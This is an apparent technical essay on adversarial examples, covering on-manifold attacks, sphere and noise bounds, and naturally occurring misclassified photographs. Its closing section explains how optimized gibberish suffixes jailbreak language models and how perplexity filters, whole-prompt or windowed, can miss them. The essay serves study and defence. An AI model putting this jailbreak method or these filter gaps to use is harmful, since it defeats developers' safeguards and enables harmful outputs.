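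This suggests that with enough data, on-manifold errors should become rare. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable* by training networks to classify 60 by 60 pixel images of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. Their program computes 100 points from a latent code of 1,200 numbers, draws the curve through them and checks whether any of its segments cross. The image depends only on the positions of those points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. A network trained on 66,355,200 different images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, classified 98.75% of new images correctly. Accuracy was 97.95% with about 2 million training images and 89.35% with about 33,000.

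They attacked this network both in pixel space and on the manifold. A pixel attack with a total length of 0.15, which averages 0.0025 per pixel and is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. For the on-manifold attack, they tried nine limits on the change to the latent code and recomputed the correct label after each attack. The most damaging limit left accuracy at 94.8%. Confining the search to the manifold thus reduced the error rate under attack from about 87% to about 5%.

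The remaining errors were also more understandable, because many were on images close to the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated each image's distance from this boundary by moving its latent code until the correct label changed. About 6% of all images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. In many of these misclassified images, the crossing is hard to spot. Errors from the on-manifold attack also tended to be closer to the boundary than typical images were. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer than average, so many of them were on images with an obvious crossing.

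The on-manifold attack may have missed some errors, however. It raises the loss for the original label, which tends to push the curve towards the true boundary. Once the curve crosses it, the network should change its answer. Larger attacks changed the correct label more often and sometimes made the curve easier to classify, so accuracy rose again. A search that backed up whenever the correct label changed, or kept the worst result from all nine limits, might have found more errors, but it would have to find far more to match the pixel attack.

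Results for rendered scenes look much less favourable to the network. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, all with the same plain material and background. Each scene has a camera, described by ten numbers, and one to four lights, each described by eleven. The training and test settings were drawn from the same fixed ranges, so any image rendered with settings in those ranges belongs to the training distribution. Starting from a correctly classified image, an evolutionary search varied the camera or lighting settings, using the results of each round to choose the next variations, until it found an error or stopped without finding one. The search didn't change the object, so the correct label stayed the same.

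The search changed the camera settings and found a nearby error for 71% of the images that ResNet18, a widely used image network, had classified correctly. The average change was 1.83% of the settings' range. Lighting changes worked for 42% of images, with an average change of 6.52%. These success rates are high for images that the renderer could have produced during training, but ResNet18 correctly classified only 75% of ordinary test images. The table compares the seven networks' ordinary accuracy with the search's success rates.

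| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Aliased | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly Shift Invariant | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeIT Distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The less accurate networks were nearly always easier to fool by moving the camera. This is only a loose check, since there were just seven networks and their designs differed, but it agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found when they varied the amount of training data. It is unsurprising that a search finds an error near most images when the network misclassifies a quarter or more of all scenes. The errors did not cluster around particular camera positions or unusual angles such as upside-down views, so a defender could not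 avoid them by excluding a few viewpoints.

The errors that Madan and colleagues found are not necessarily near the original image in the sense that pixel attacks use. Moving the camera by 2% of its range can shift every edge in the picture, which may change many pixel values a great deal even though the scene looks almost the same.

Madan and colleagues say their results support the theory that most high-dimensional data lie close to a true class boundary, so that a slightly misplaced decision boundary causes errors near most of them. The rendered scenes can't really test this, because no camera movement turns a chair into a car and the search never crosses a true boundary. The evidence for the theory comes mainly from artificial points drawn from two separate boxes, where the errors did lie near the edge of a class.

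### Searches on an approximate manifold

Because photographs have no known program that draws them, Stutz and colleagues trained networks to generate images of each class and searched for errors in the latent space of those networks. The attack made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. But some of the resulting images, including an irregular A, probably lie off the true manifold, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic. The relationship between ordinary and on-manifold error was also weaker for clothing than for letters, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the generating networks.

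Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used generative networks to compare on-manifold attacks with ordinary ones. They attacked both normally trained classifiers and classifiers trained adversarially on pixel perturbations. The table shows accuracy after each attack, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

| Data set and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack through a generating network |
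|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that approximate on-manifold attacks, made through a generative network, succeed more often than off-manifold attacks on pixels, however the classifier was trained. But with ordinary training, the generative attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The pixel attack was stronger on MNIST and slightly stronger on ImageNet. After adversarial training on the pixel attack, the generative attack was far stronger on all three data sets. Training on the generative attack instead had the opposite effect. On MNIST, it left accuracy at 96.78%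 under the generative attack but only 2.11% under the pixel attack.

The two attacks had different limits, which weakens the evidence that adversarial training protects only against off-manifold attacks. The pixel attack could change each CIFAR-10 value by at most 8/255, the same limit used in the network's adversarial training. The generative attack limited only the latent code, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting image could be far from the original. The network may have failed because the changes were larger than those it was trained on, whether or not the images stayed on the manifold.

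Their second approximation avoids this problem. They calculated the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and let the attack change an image only along those directions, with the same limit on the size of the change as in an ordinary attack. An attack along the 500 directions with the most variation reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 12%. An attack along the 500 with the least variation reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. The classifier was vulnerable in both sets of directions, and somewhat more so in those where images vary most.

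These 500 directions only roughly approximate the manifold, though. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that real CIFAR-10 images of a single class spread over 10 to 20 dimensions, but such a manifold can curve through many more directions than that. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but varies in both directions of its plane, and a step from the circle towards its centre leaves it. Similarly, adding a faint, broad patch of light to a picture of a cat might use only common directions of variation and still produce a picture that no camera would take.

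### Why the studies disagree

These studies differ mainly in whether the researchers knew the manifold. An attack through a generating network searches for any latent code that raises the classifier's loss, and a defective image may raise it as much as a realistic one, so the search can exploit the generating network's mistakes. Using a separate decoder for each class does not guarantee the correct label, because a decoder trained on cats may produce an image that is barely a cat. The drawing programs for letters and curves do not have these problems. On photographs, such an attack shows only that classifiers fail on images a generating network can produce, which is a weaker result than finding errors on a known manifold.

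Madan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they extended their search to ImageNet. Using a network that generates new views of a photograph, they found slight viewpoint changes that caused errors in both ResNet18 and CLIP. They removed blurry images by eye and describe the rest as only approximately within the distribution.

The amount of training data matters too. The curve classifier made errors on 1.25% of ordinary images, compared with 25% for ResNet18 on the rendered scenes and 8.2% for the CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues attacked with a generating network. Since on-manifold errors seem to become rarer as ordinary accuracy improves, these differences alone would make the curve classifier harder to attack. But it had unlimited, perfectly labelled data, while photographs are limited in both number and label quality. In a further experiment at 120 by 120 pixels, Kindermans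 and Staats measured accuracy of 99.59% without an attack and 98.62% under the best on-manifold attack, while vulnerability to pixel attacks got worse.

Kindermans and Staats also tried to bring the pixel attacks inside the training distribution by adding random noise to every training image. This raised the network's accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Training on correctly labeled images slightly off the manifold can therefore remove most of the vulnerability, at least for simple curves. The method worked much less well for photographs. When Kindermans and Staats split the perturbations against the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part.

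### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

On-manifold errors can be easy to find even with a large, accurate data set. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to describe exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one.

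They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, 10 million from each sphere. It made no errors, so its error rate was probably below about one in 10 million. They then ran an attack that moved a point around its own sphere. After every step, the attack rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stayed on the manifold and kept its label. The attack found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one it found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

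A simpler network shows how someone can be right about 20 million random points and still wrong about points close to them. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the α's depend on the network's weights. To classify every point correctly, all 500 α's must lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them lay outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point on the inner sphere has squared coordinates of about 1/500 each, so the sum is close to the average of the α's. If that average is 0.8, the point is safely inside the boundary. But suppose one α is 1.2. An attacker who moves the point towards that axis increases the sum, and at the axis itself it reaches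 1.2. The network then places the point on the wrong sphere. Random points almost never come near a single axis in 500 dimensions, so random testing misses the error.

When the same network was trained on 50 million points, all its α's were correct and it had no adversarial examples. Enough data and a suitable network can therefore eliminate these errors, although the ellipsoid suits this task unusually well. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started training with every α correct. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because the training objective can improve on average even when a few rare points get worse.

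*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay about adversarial examples, describes a disagreement over how far this kind of repair can go. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained in the usual way, by gradually adjusting weights, would keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look like typical training data but that the network labels wrongly. He did not expect any feasible amount of extra computing power to remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work if the network were large enough and had enough data.

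Data may be the harder of Christiano's two conditions to meet. In the box experiment, Madan and colleagues drew every coordinate from one range for the first class and from a separate range for the second, so even a simple decision tree can separate the classes. Neural networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every point until the training set reached a critical size. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 raised that size almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not help. Chance also played a part. One robust network in 20 dimensions became vulnerable again when they retrained it from different random starting weights.

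Gilmer and colleagues proved that no classifier, whatever its design, could keep its errors far from most points on the sphere unless it made extremely few of them. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, n the number of dimensions, and d the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then, approximately,

$$d \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, it is 2.33.

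Even rare errors on a high-dimensional sphere must lie close to most other points, because most of the surface is near the equator, wherever one puts the poles. Any one coordinate of a random point on the 500-dimensional sphere has a standard deviation of only 0.045. Errors are as far as possible from other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, where most points lie. Any other arrangement of the same size brings errors closer still. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises this maximum distance only from about 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were about as far away as the theorem permits.

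No distribution filter could help with this task, because every error lies exactly on one of the spheres and is as likely as any correctly classified point on that sphere.

### Errors in random noise

A similar argument applies to photographs with random noise added. It does not require knowledge of the image manifold, because the researchers choose the noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered a clean image with an independent, normally distributed amount of noise added to each value. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of values, the typical length of the noise vector is

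$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

For an ImageNet photograph, with its 150,528 values, and σ = 0.1, the typical length is about 39.

Suppose the classifier is linear, so that its errors occupy a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at this boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many other directions the noise has. If the boundary is a distance d from the clean image and the error rate in noise is μ, then

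$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For a 1% error rate, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so d is about 0.23. An image with typical noise is about 39 away from the clean one, and the nearest error is 167 times closer. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over all the values averages 0.0006 per value, which is invisible. In three dimensions, the typical noise length would be 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not seem surprisingly close.

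Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula predicts the distance to their errors. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate around each test image, then ran an attack to find a nearby error. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction. On one photograph of a panda, for example, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error 0.246 away, fairly close to the 0.189 that the attack found. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away, so the rate of poodle errors did not give a good estimate of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

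They also drew flat slices through image space that contained the clean image, a misclassified image produced by random noise and another produced by an attack. In the slices they describe as typical, both errors lay in the same connected region, which had an almost straight edge. The attack's error differed from other points in the region only in its closeness to the clean image. On this view, adversarial examples are the nearest part of a large region of ordinary errors, so attacks don't depend on rare, isolated errors.

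The half-space calculation is an approximation for neural networks, but a related result holds for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a classifier makes errors on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy version to its nearest error satisfies

$$d_{\text{median}} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The limit is exact when the errors form a half-space. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of all noisy images must be within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks and found them close to the limit. Adversarial training increased the distances, mostly by reducing the error rate in noise. Several defences that had failed under stronger attacks had not improved accuracy in noise either, so a test with random noise might have exposed them.

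### What the bounds assume about images

The Gaussian inequality holds for any classifier, but it limits how far typical noisy images are from an error, not how far the clean photograph is. A classifier could be right about every image within 38.96 of a certain photograph and wrong about everything further away. With σ = 0.1, it would be wrong about roughly 1% of the noisy versions, and nearly all the noisy versions would be close to an error, as the inequality requires. The clean photograph, however, would be almost 39 away from one. Ford and colleagues' measurements show that real networks do not behave like this, but the theorem does not rule it out. They also found an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but was no more accurate in noise.

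Photographs with this much added noise are also outside the natural distribution, unless the camera itself produces such noise. Ford and colleagues show that adversarial examples accompany errors on randomly corrupted images, but not that a classifier with errors on clean, ordinary photographs must have adversarial examples nearby.

The sphere theorem makes that connection, but only for points that vary equally in all 500 directions. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If photographs of one class spread over about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the argument is much weaker. For a sphere with n = 20 and a 1% error rate, the formula gives a limit of about 0.52, five times as large as for n = 500. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. It may have missed some, since Madan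 and colleagues found errors in their 20-dimensional boxes with an evolutionary search.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST, where about 100 directions account for most of the variation. Instead of training a classifier, they drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most and counted all the images on one side as errors. When 1% of digits were errors, the average distance from the digits to the boundary was 6.59. So no one can prove that a 1% error rate on MNIST always brings errors closer than that on average. They drew a second boundary across a direction with little variation, and the average distance was only 0.084 even though just 0.01% of digits were errors. This second boundary is similar to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries.

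A classifier's error rate on real images does not determine how far those images are from its nearest errors. An ordinary MNIST network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of about 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with twice the error rate, the estimated distance was 5.0.

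## Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers

Unaltered photographs lie on the manifold of photographs, so a researcher can look for natural errors by collecting many of them and keeping the ones a classifier gets wrong.

### Selecting photographs by failure

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the collection that includes the swimming alligator, in this way. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a gross mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier would not qualify, because few people can tell them apart. They then downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist.

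Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any of ten croppings correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also capped each kind of confusion at 15 images, so that no single mistake dominated, and picked clear pictures by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and they chose 80, though they say hundreds more would have qualified. The finished collection has 7,500 images.

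These photographs were selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so the results for other networks are more informative. Classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
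| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

AlexNet and DenseNet also misclassified almost all the photographs that fooled ResNet-50. If the networks made their errors independently, the two would have scored about as well as usual. Even DeiT, a vision transformer from the end of 2020 with a quite different design, got most of the photographs wrong. An attacker could therefore find such photographs with a public network and try them on a system they cannot access.

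The obvious remedies did little to help. Pre-training ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images raised its accuracy to 11.41%, and adversarial training on pixel perturbations lowered it to 1.68%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. The errors evidently don't come from a simple flaw that a few thousand examples can correct.

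### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects

A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot correctly label an object outside the list. It could still give every class a low probability, which a defender could use as a simple distribution filter that flags unfamiliar images.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second collection, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier's confidence can be used to filter out unfamiliar images. They took photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 familiar classes, and kept images that ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. For example, Tyrannosaurus is not one of the 1,000 classes, but it looks rather like triceratops, which is. They selected 2,000 such images by hand, mixed them with ordinary photographs, and ranked all the images by the classifier's confidence, from lowest to highest. If the filter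 worked, the unfamiliar images would come first.

Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of unfamiliar images among those flagged as the cut-off loosens. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 16.67%, the share of unfamiliar images in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%. ResNet-50's result was expected because the researchers had picked images that defeat this filter with that network. But the filter did little better with networks not used in the selection, and three alternative detectors brought no substantial improvement.

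Lau, Kim and colleagues extended the method in *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They ran EfficientDet-D7, one of the best detectors of the time, on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs. It appeared to make at least one mistake with a confidence above 80% in 43,860 of them. Annotators then removed the cases where the original label was wrong or the object was blurred, hidden or badly framed. That left 7,934 photographs, or about one in 240 of the collection, with errors such as a shark labelled as an airplane and a coin labelled as a clock.

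Mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, rewards both finding objects and labelling them correctly. EfficientDet-D7, which was used to select the new photographs, fell from 53.4 on a standard test set to 13.6 on those photographs, a drop of 74.5%. Faster RCNN, an older detector, fell from 21.2 to 13.5, a drop of 36.3%. Most of the difference between these drops comes from the detectors' starting scores, since all seven detectors tested scored between 10.0 and 15.2 on the new photographs. EfficientDet-D4, a smaller version that was not used in the selection, fell by about 70%, to 15.0.

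Some of these errors resemble those in ImageNet-O, because the detectors could recognize only 80 categories, which did not include sharks. When Lau and colleagues excluded errors on objects outside these categories, EfficientDet-D7's score rose to 26.6, still only half its usual level.

### What a higher score on ImageNet-A means

Accuracy on ImageNet-A later rose. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, cite a score of 83.7% for a much larger network trained with many extra images. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report an average of 86.6% for a model trained on billions of captioned images, without separate training on ImageNet's labels. Their average covers six test sets, including ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A alone could be higher or lower.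 Still, the average suggests that the gains extend beyond ImageNet-A. Several of their changes to training also raised the six-set average two or three times as much as they raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The rise in accuracy from 2% to over 80% shows that newer networks correctly classify most of the photographs chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on other photographs. Suppose a new network scores 99% on ImageNet-A but misclassifies one in 1,000 of the photographs that people upload. Someone with 100 million uploads could still gather about 100,000 failures. The network would score zero on that collection, which would be more than ten times the size of ImageNet-A.

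Lau and colleagues did something close to this for detectors. EfficientDet-D7 was far more accurate than Faster RCNN on ordinary photographs, but a new selection of photographs against it turned up thousands of clear mistakes and lowered its accuracy to the older detector's level. Progress still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to go through more photographs to find each failure. One could measure that progress by repeating the selection against each new network and comparing the share of photographs that remain after filtering. For dragonflies and ResNet-50, that share was 11%.

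Leakage is also a problem. Li and colleagues warn that extra training data from the internet may come from similar sources to the photographs in ImageNet-A. A network might then do well partly because it was trained on the same pictures, or others from the same albums.

### How natural the photographs are

The photographs in ImageNet-A are natural in that cameras took them and people can recognise most of them. They are not typical of ImageNet, and Hendrycks and colleagues say so themselves. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a network's internal responses to two collections of images:

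$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average responses to the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the responses vary within each. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set.

That is a large shift, but it is measured between whole collections and wouldn't necessarily help a filter, which has to judge one photograph at a time. ImageNet is itself an unusual sample, since its photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a filter strict enough to reject everything unlike them would probably reject many harmless wildlife photographs too. The 80 dragonflies are about one in 1,000 of the downloads, but much of that rarity comes from the cap and the hand selection. More than one in ten of the downloads had already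 fooled both versions of ResNet-50, although some of those may have had wrong labels or no visible dragonfly.

Li and colleagues suspected that the backgrounds make the photographs difficult. Stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A are lying on a shore or hanging in the air. Many objects in ImageNet-A are also small or surrounded by clutter. To test the idea, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers cropped away everything outside it. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from zero to 25.17%. The best network they tested, an EfficientNet-B7 trained partly on adversarial examples, improved from 44.73% to 59.63%.

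Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object, because the network receives an image of fixed size. When Li and colleagues removed the background but kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 classified 16.94% of the images correctly. About two thirds of its improvement therefore came from losing the background and the rest from enlargement. ResNet-50 started at zero only because the photographs were selected for fooling it, so almost any change to them might have led it to classify a few correctly. This effect probably explains little of the gain, because a newly trained ResNet-50 reached only 2.17% on the uncropped photographs, and one that Li and colleagues adapted to larger images reached 3.91%.

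Backgrounds do not explain the detectors' errors. Lau and colleagues cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto beaches, forests, roads and other scenes, and the detector's confidence hardly changed. A detector that used the background might have been less confident that an underwater object was an airplane. In another test, they swapped patches inside the bounding box until the object's shape was barely recognisable. Confidence fell only modestly, which suggests that the detector relied on local texture. Their photographs were also concentrated in regions that the detectors' training set covered thinly. Divers often take underwater pictures, for instance, but the training set contained few because it had no category for fish.

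People find some of these images hard too. Li and colleagues recropped part of ImageNet-A so that each object filled about as much of the picture as it would in ImageNet, and kept 3,286 images that ResNet-50 still got wrong. They trained four people on the 200 classes, but two could not reach 90% on ordinary photographs and dropped out. The other two recognised 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600, compared with 49.57% for the best network on the full set. There were 47 images that neither person recognised, and the networks also tended to do worse on the images that people found hard. With only two people, the exact gap between people and networks is uncertain.

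A few of the apparent failures are due to problems with the photographs or their labels. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs from ImageNet-A before cropping because they were unrecognisable or showed objects from several classes. One was labelled "ambulance" but showed no ambulance. The removed photographs make up less than 2% of the collection, too few to affect the main result.

### Attackers who can submit anything

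Selecting photographs is also a realistic form of attack. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that appeared to assume an attacker can make only small changes, but they think hardly any real attacker faces that limit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television to evade a copyright detector. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

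The simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences against small perturbations can make this easier, because many reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training more than doubled a CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate on such images, which would cut the average number an attacker needs from about 12 to about 5. Gilmer and colleagues also found people doing much the same for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog. The photographs that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

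Resistance to small perturbations also doesn't carry over to large ones. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels in images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits easy to read, and the accuracy of the best defended network fell to zero. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit, and half the time they caused an error within six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of this argument in the paper itself. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε explores a tiny part of image space, yet it almost always finds an error in an undefended network. A defence that reduces accuracy may therefore be worthwhile if attacks are frequent enough. In one comparison the paper reproduces, the better of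 two defences was preferable to none only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Small perturbations also test what a network has learned. An image close enough to a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so a researcher can label it correctly without asking anyone. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check a network automatically on images that are not this close to a labeled photograph. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O took graduate students several months, and ImageNet-A still contains some wrong labels. A network that changes its answer when each pixel changes by an invisible amount has not learned what people mean by "cat", whether or not a criminal would use the attack.

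The test is well defined but hard to carry out. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable in general, and stronger attacks later showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. The test can show that a network has not learned the concept, but not that it has. Goodfellow and his co-authors on the early work had hoped that solving this toy problem would help with others, but the best solutions mostly trained networks on the test itself and did not generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network did slightly worse on ImageNet-A than an ordinary one.

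## Optimized gibberish suffixes and perplexity filters

In 2023, a distribution filter looked more promising for text than for photographs, because the most widely discussed jailbreaks ended in strings that nobody would type. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that finds these gibberish suffixes automatically. Its suffixes made Vicuna, an openly available model, comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. On commercial models, success rates reached 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% for Claude. Developers have since replaced these models, but the reason the suffixes were unreadable still applies.

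### Why the search ends in gibberish

The search looks for a suffix s that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. If q is the harmful request and y* is an agreeable opening of a few words, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid q, s)$$

Zou and colleagues chose this target because a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer.

The formula used to score suffixes does not include p(s), the probability of the suffix itself. A suffix of plain English and a suffix of broken code therefore score equally well if they make the model equally likely to begin its reply by agreeing. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason such suffixes are meaningless. Attacks on images limit the size of the change to ε so that the altered photograph still looks like a photograph, but this search has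 no similar limit to keep the suffix looking like ordinary text.

A search that doesn't select for readability will almost certainly end in gibberish, because far more suffixes are gibberish than readable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If readable text allows the equivalent of 20 choices at each step, about 10²⁶ of them are readable, or one in 10⁶⁴. Such a search would find a readable suffix only if readable suffixes were vastly more likely to work than gibberish.

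Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the same kind of search to find gibberish that made models reproduce particular sentences, and compared it with a plain instruction to repeat each sentence. The gibberish worked better on the smaller of two Llama 2 models, where the target sentences averaged 0.5 to 1.0 nats of surprise per token after the gibberish and 1.9 to 2.5 after the instruction. On Vicuna, the instruction was usually better, so the search had produced gibberish even where a readable prompt would have met its objective at least as well. They tried only one wording of the instruction, and a different readable prompt might have matched the gibberish on Llama 2 too.

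They also measured how improbable the gibberish was. Its average perplexity was 11.7, about the same as for random tokens (11.6) and far above that of natural prompts (4.1). These figures appear to be on a logarithmic scale. If they are in nats, the perplexities are roughly 120,000 for the gibberish and 60 for natural prompts.

The gibberish had some structure, however. Prompts that made the model reproduce Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%.

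Harmful sentences were, if anything, easier to produce this way than harmless ones. The smaller Llama 2 model reproduced 55% of the harmful sentences and 40% of the Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou suspect that safety training doesn't extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. But the harmful sentences were also among the easiest for the models to predict, which could explain some of the difference.

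### Averages and windows

A whole-prompt filter compares the perplexity of the entire prompt with a cut-off, so it can miss a short suffix in a long request. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and a 20-token suffix at 9 nats each, its average is 4 nats and its perplexity is about 55, which many harmless prompts exceed. With only 20 ordinary tokens, the same suffix would raise the average to 6 nats and the perplexity to about 400.

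A windowed filter calculates perplexity over short stretches of w tokens and rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds the cut-off T:

$$\max_{j}\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=j}^{j+w-1}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right) > T$$

In the example, a 10-token window inside the suffix averages 9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 8,100. The ordinary windows stay at about 20, however long the request is.

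Windowed filters can still miss short suffixes. If a filter cuts the prompt into fixed blocks of 10 tokens, a 10-token suffix may fall half in one block and half in the next. Each block then averages 6 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 400 instead of 8,100. Overlapping windows would solve this problem but would require more computation. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging each token separately, while taking its neighbours into account, so that a detector can also locate the suffix.

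Measuring perplexity over windows also makes some false alarms more likely. Suppose a harmless question of 100 tokens contains a 10-token serial number at 9 nats per token. The whole question has a perplexity of about 37, but a window over the serial number has a perplexity of 8,100, the same as the gibberish.

### The first tests

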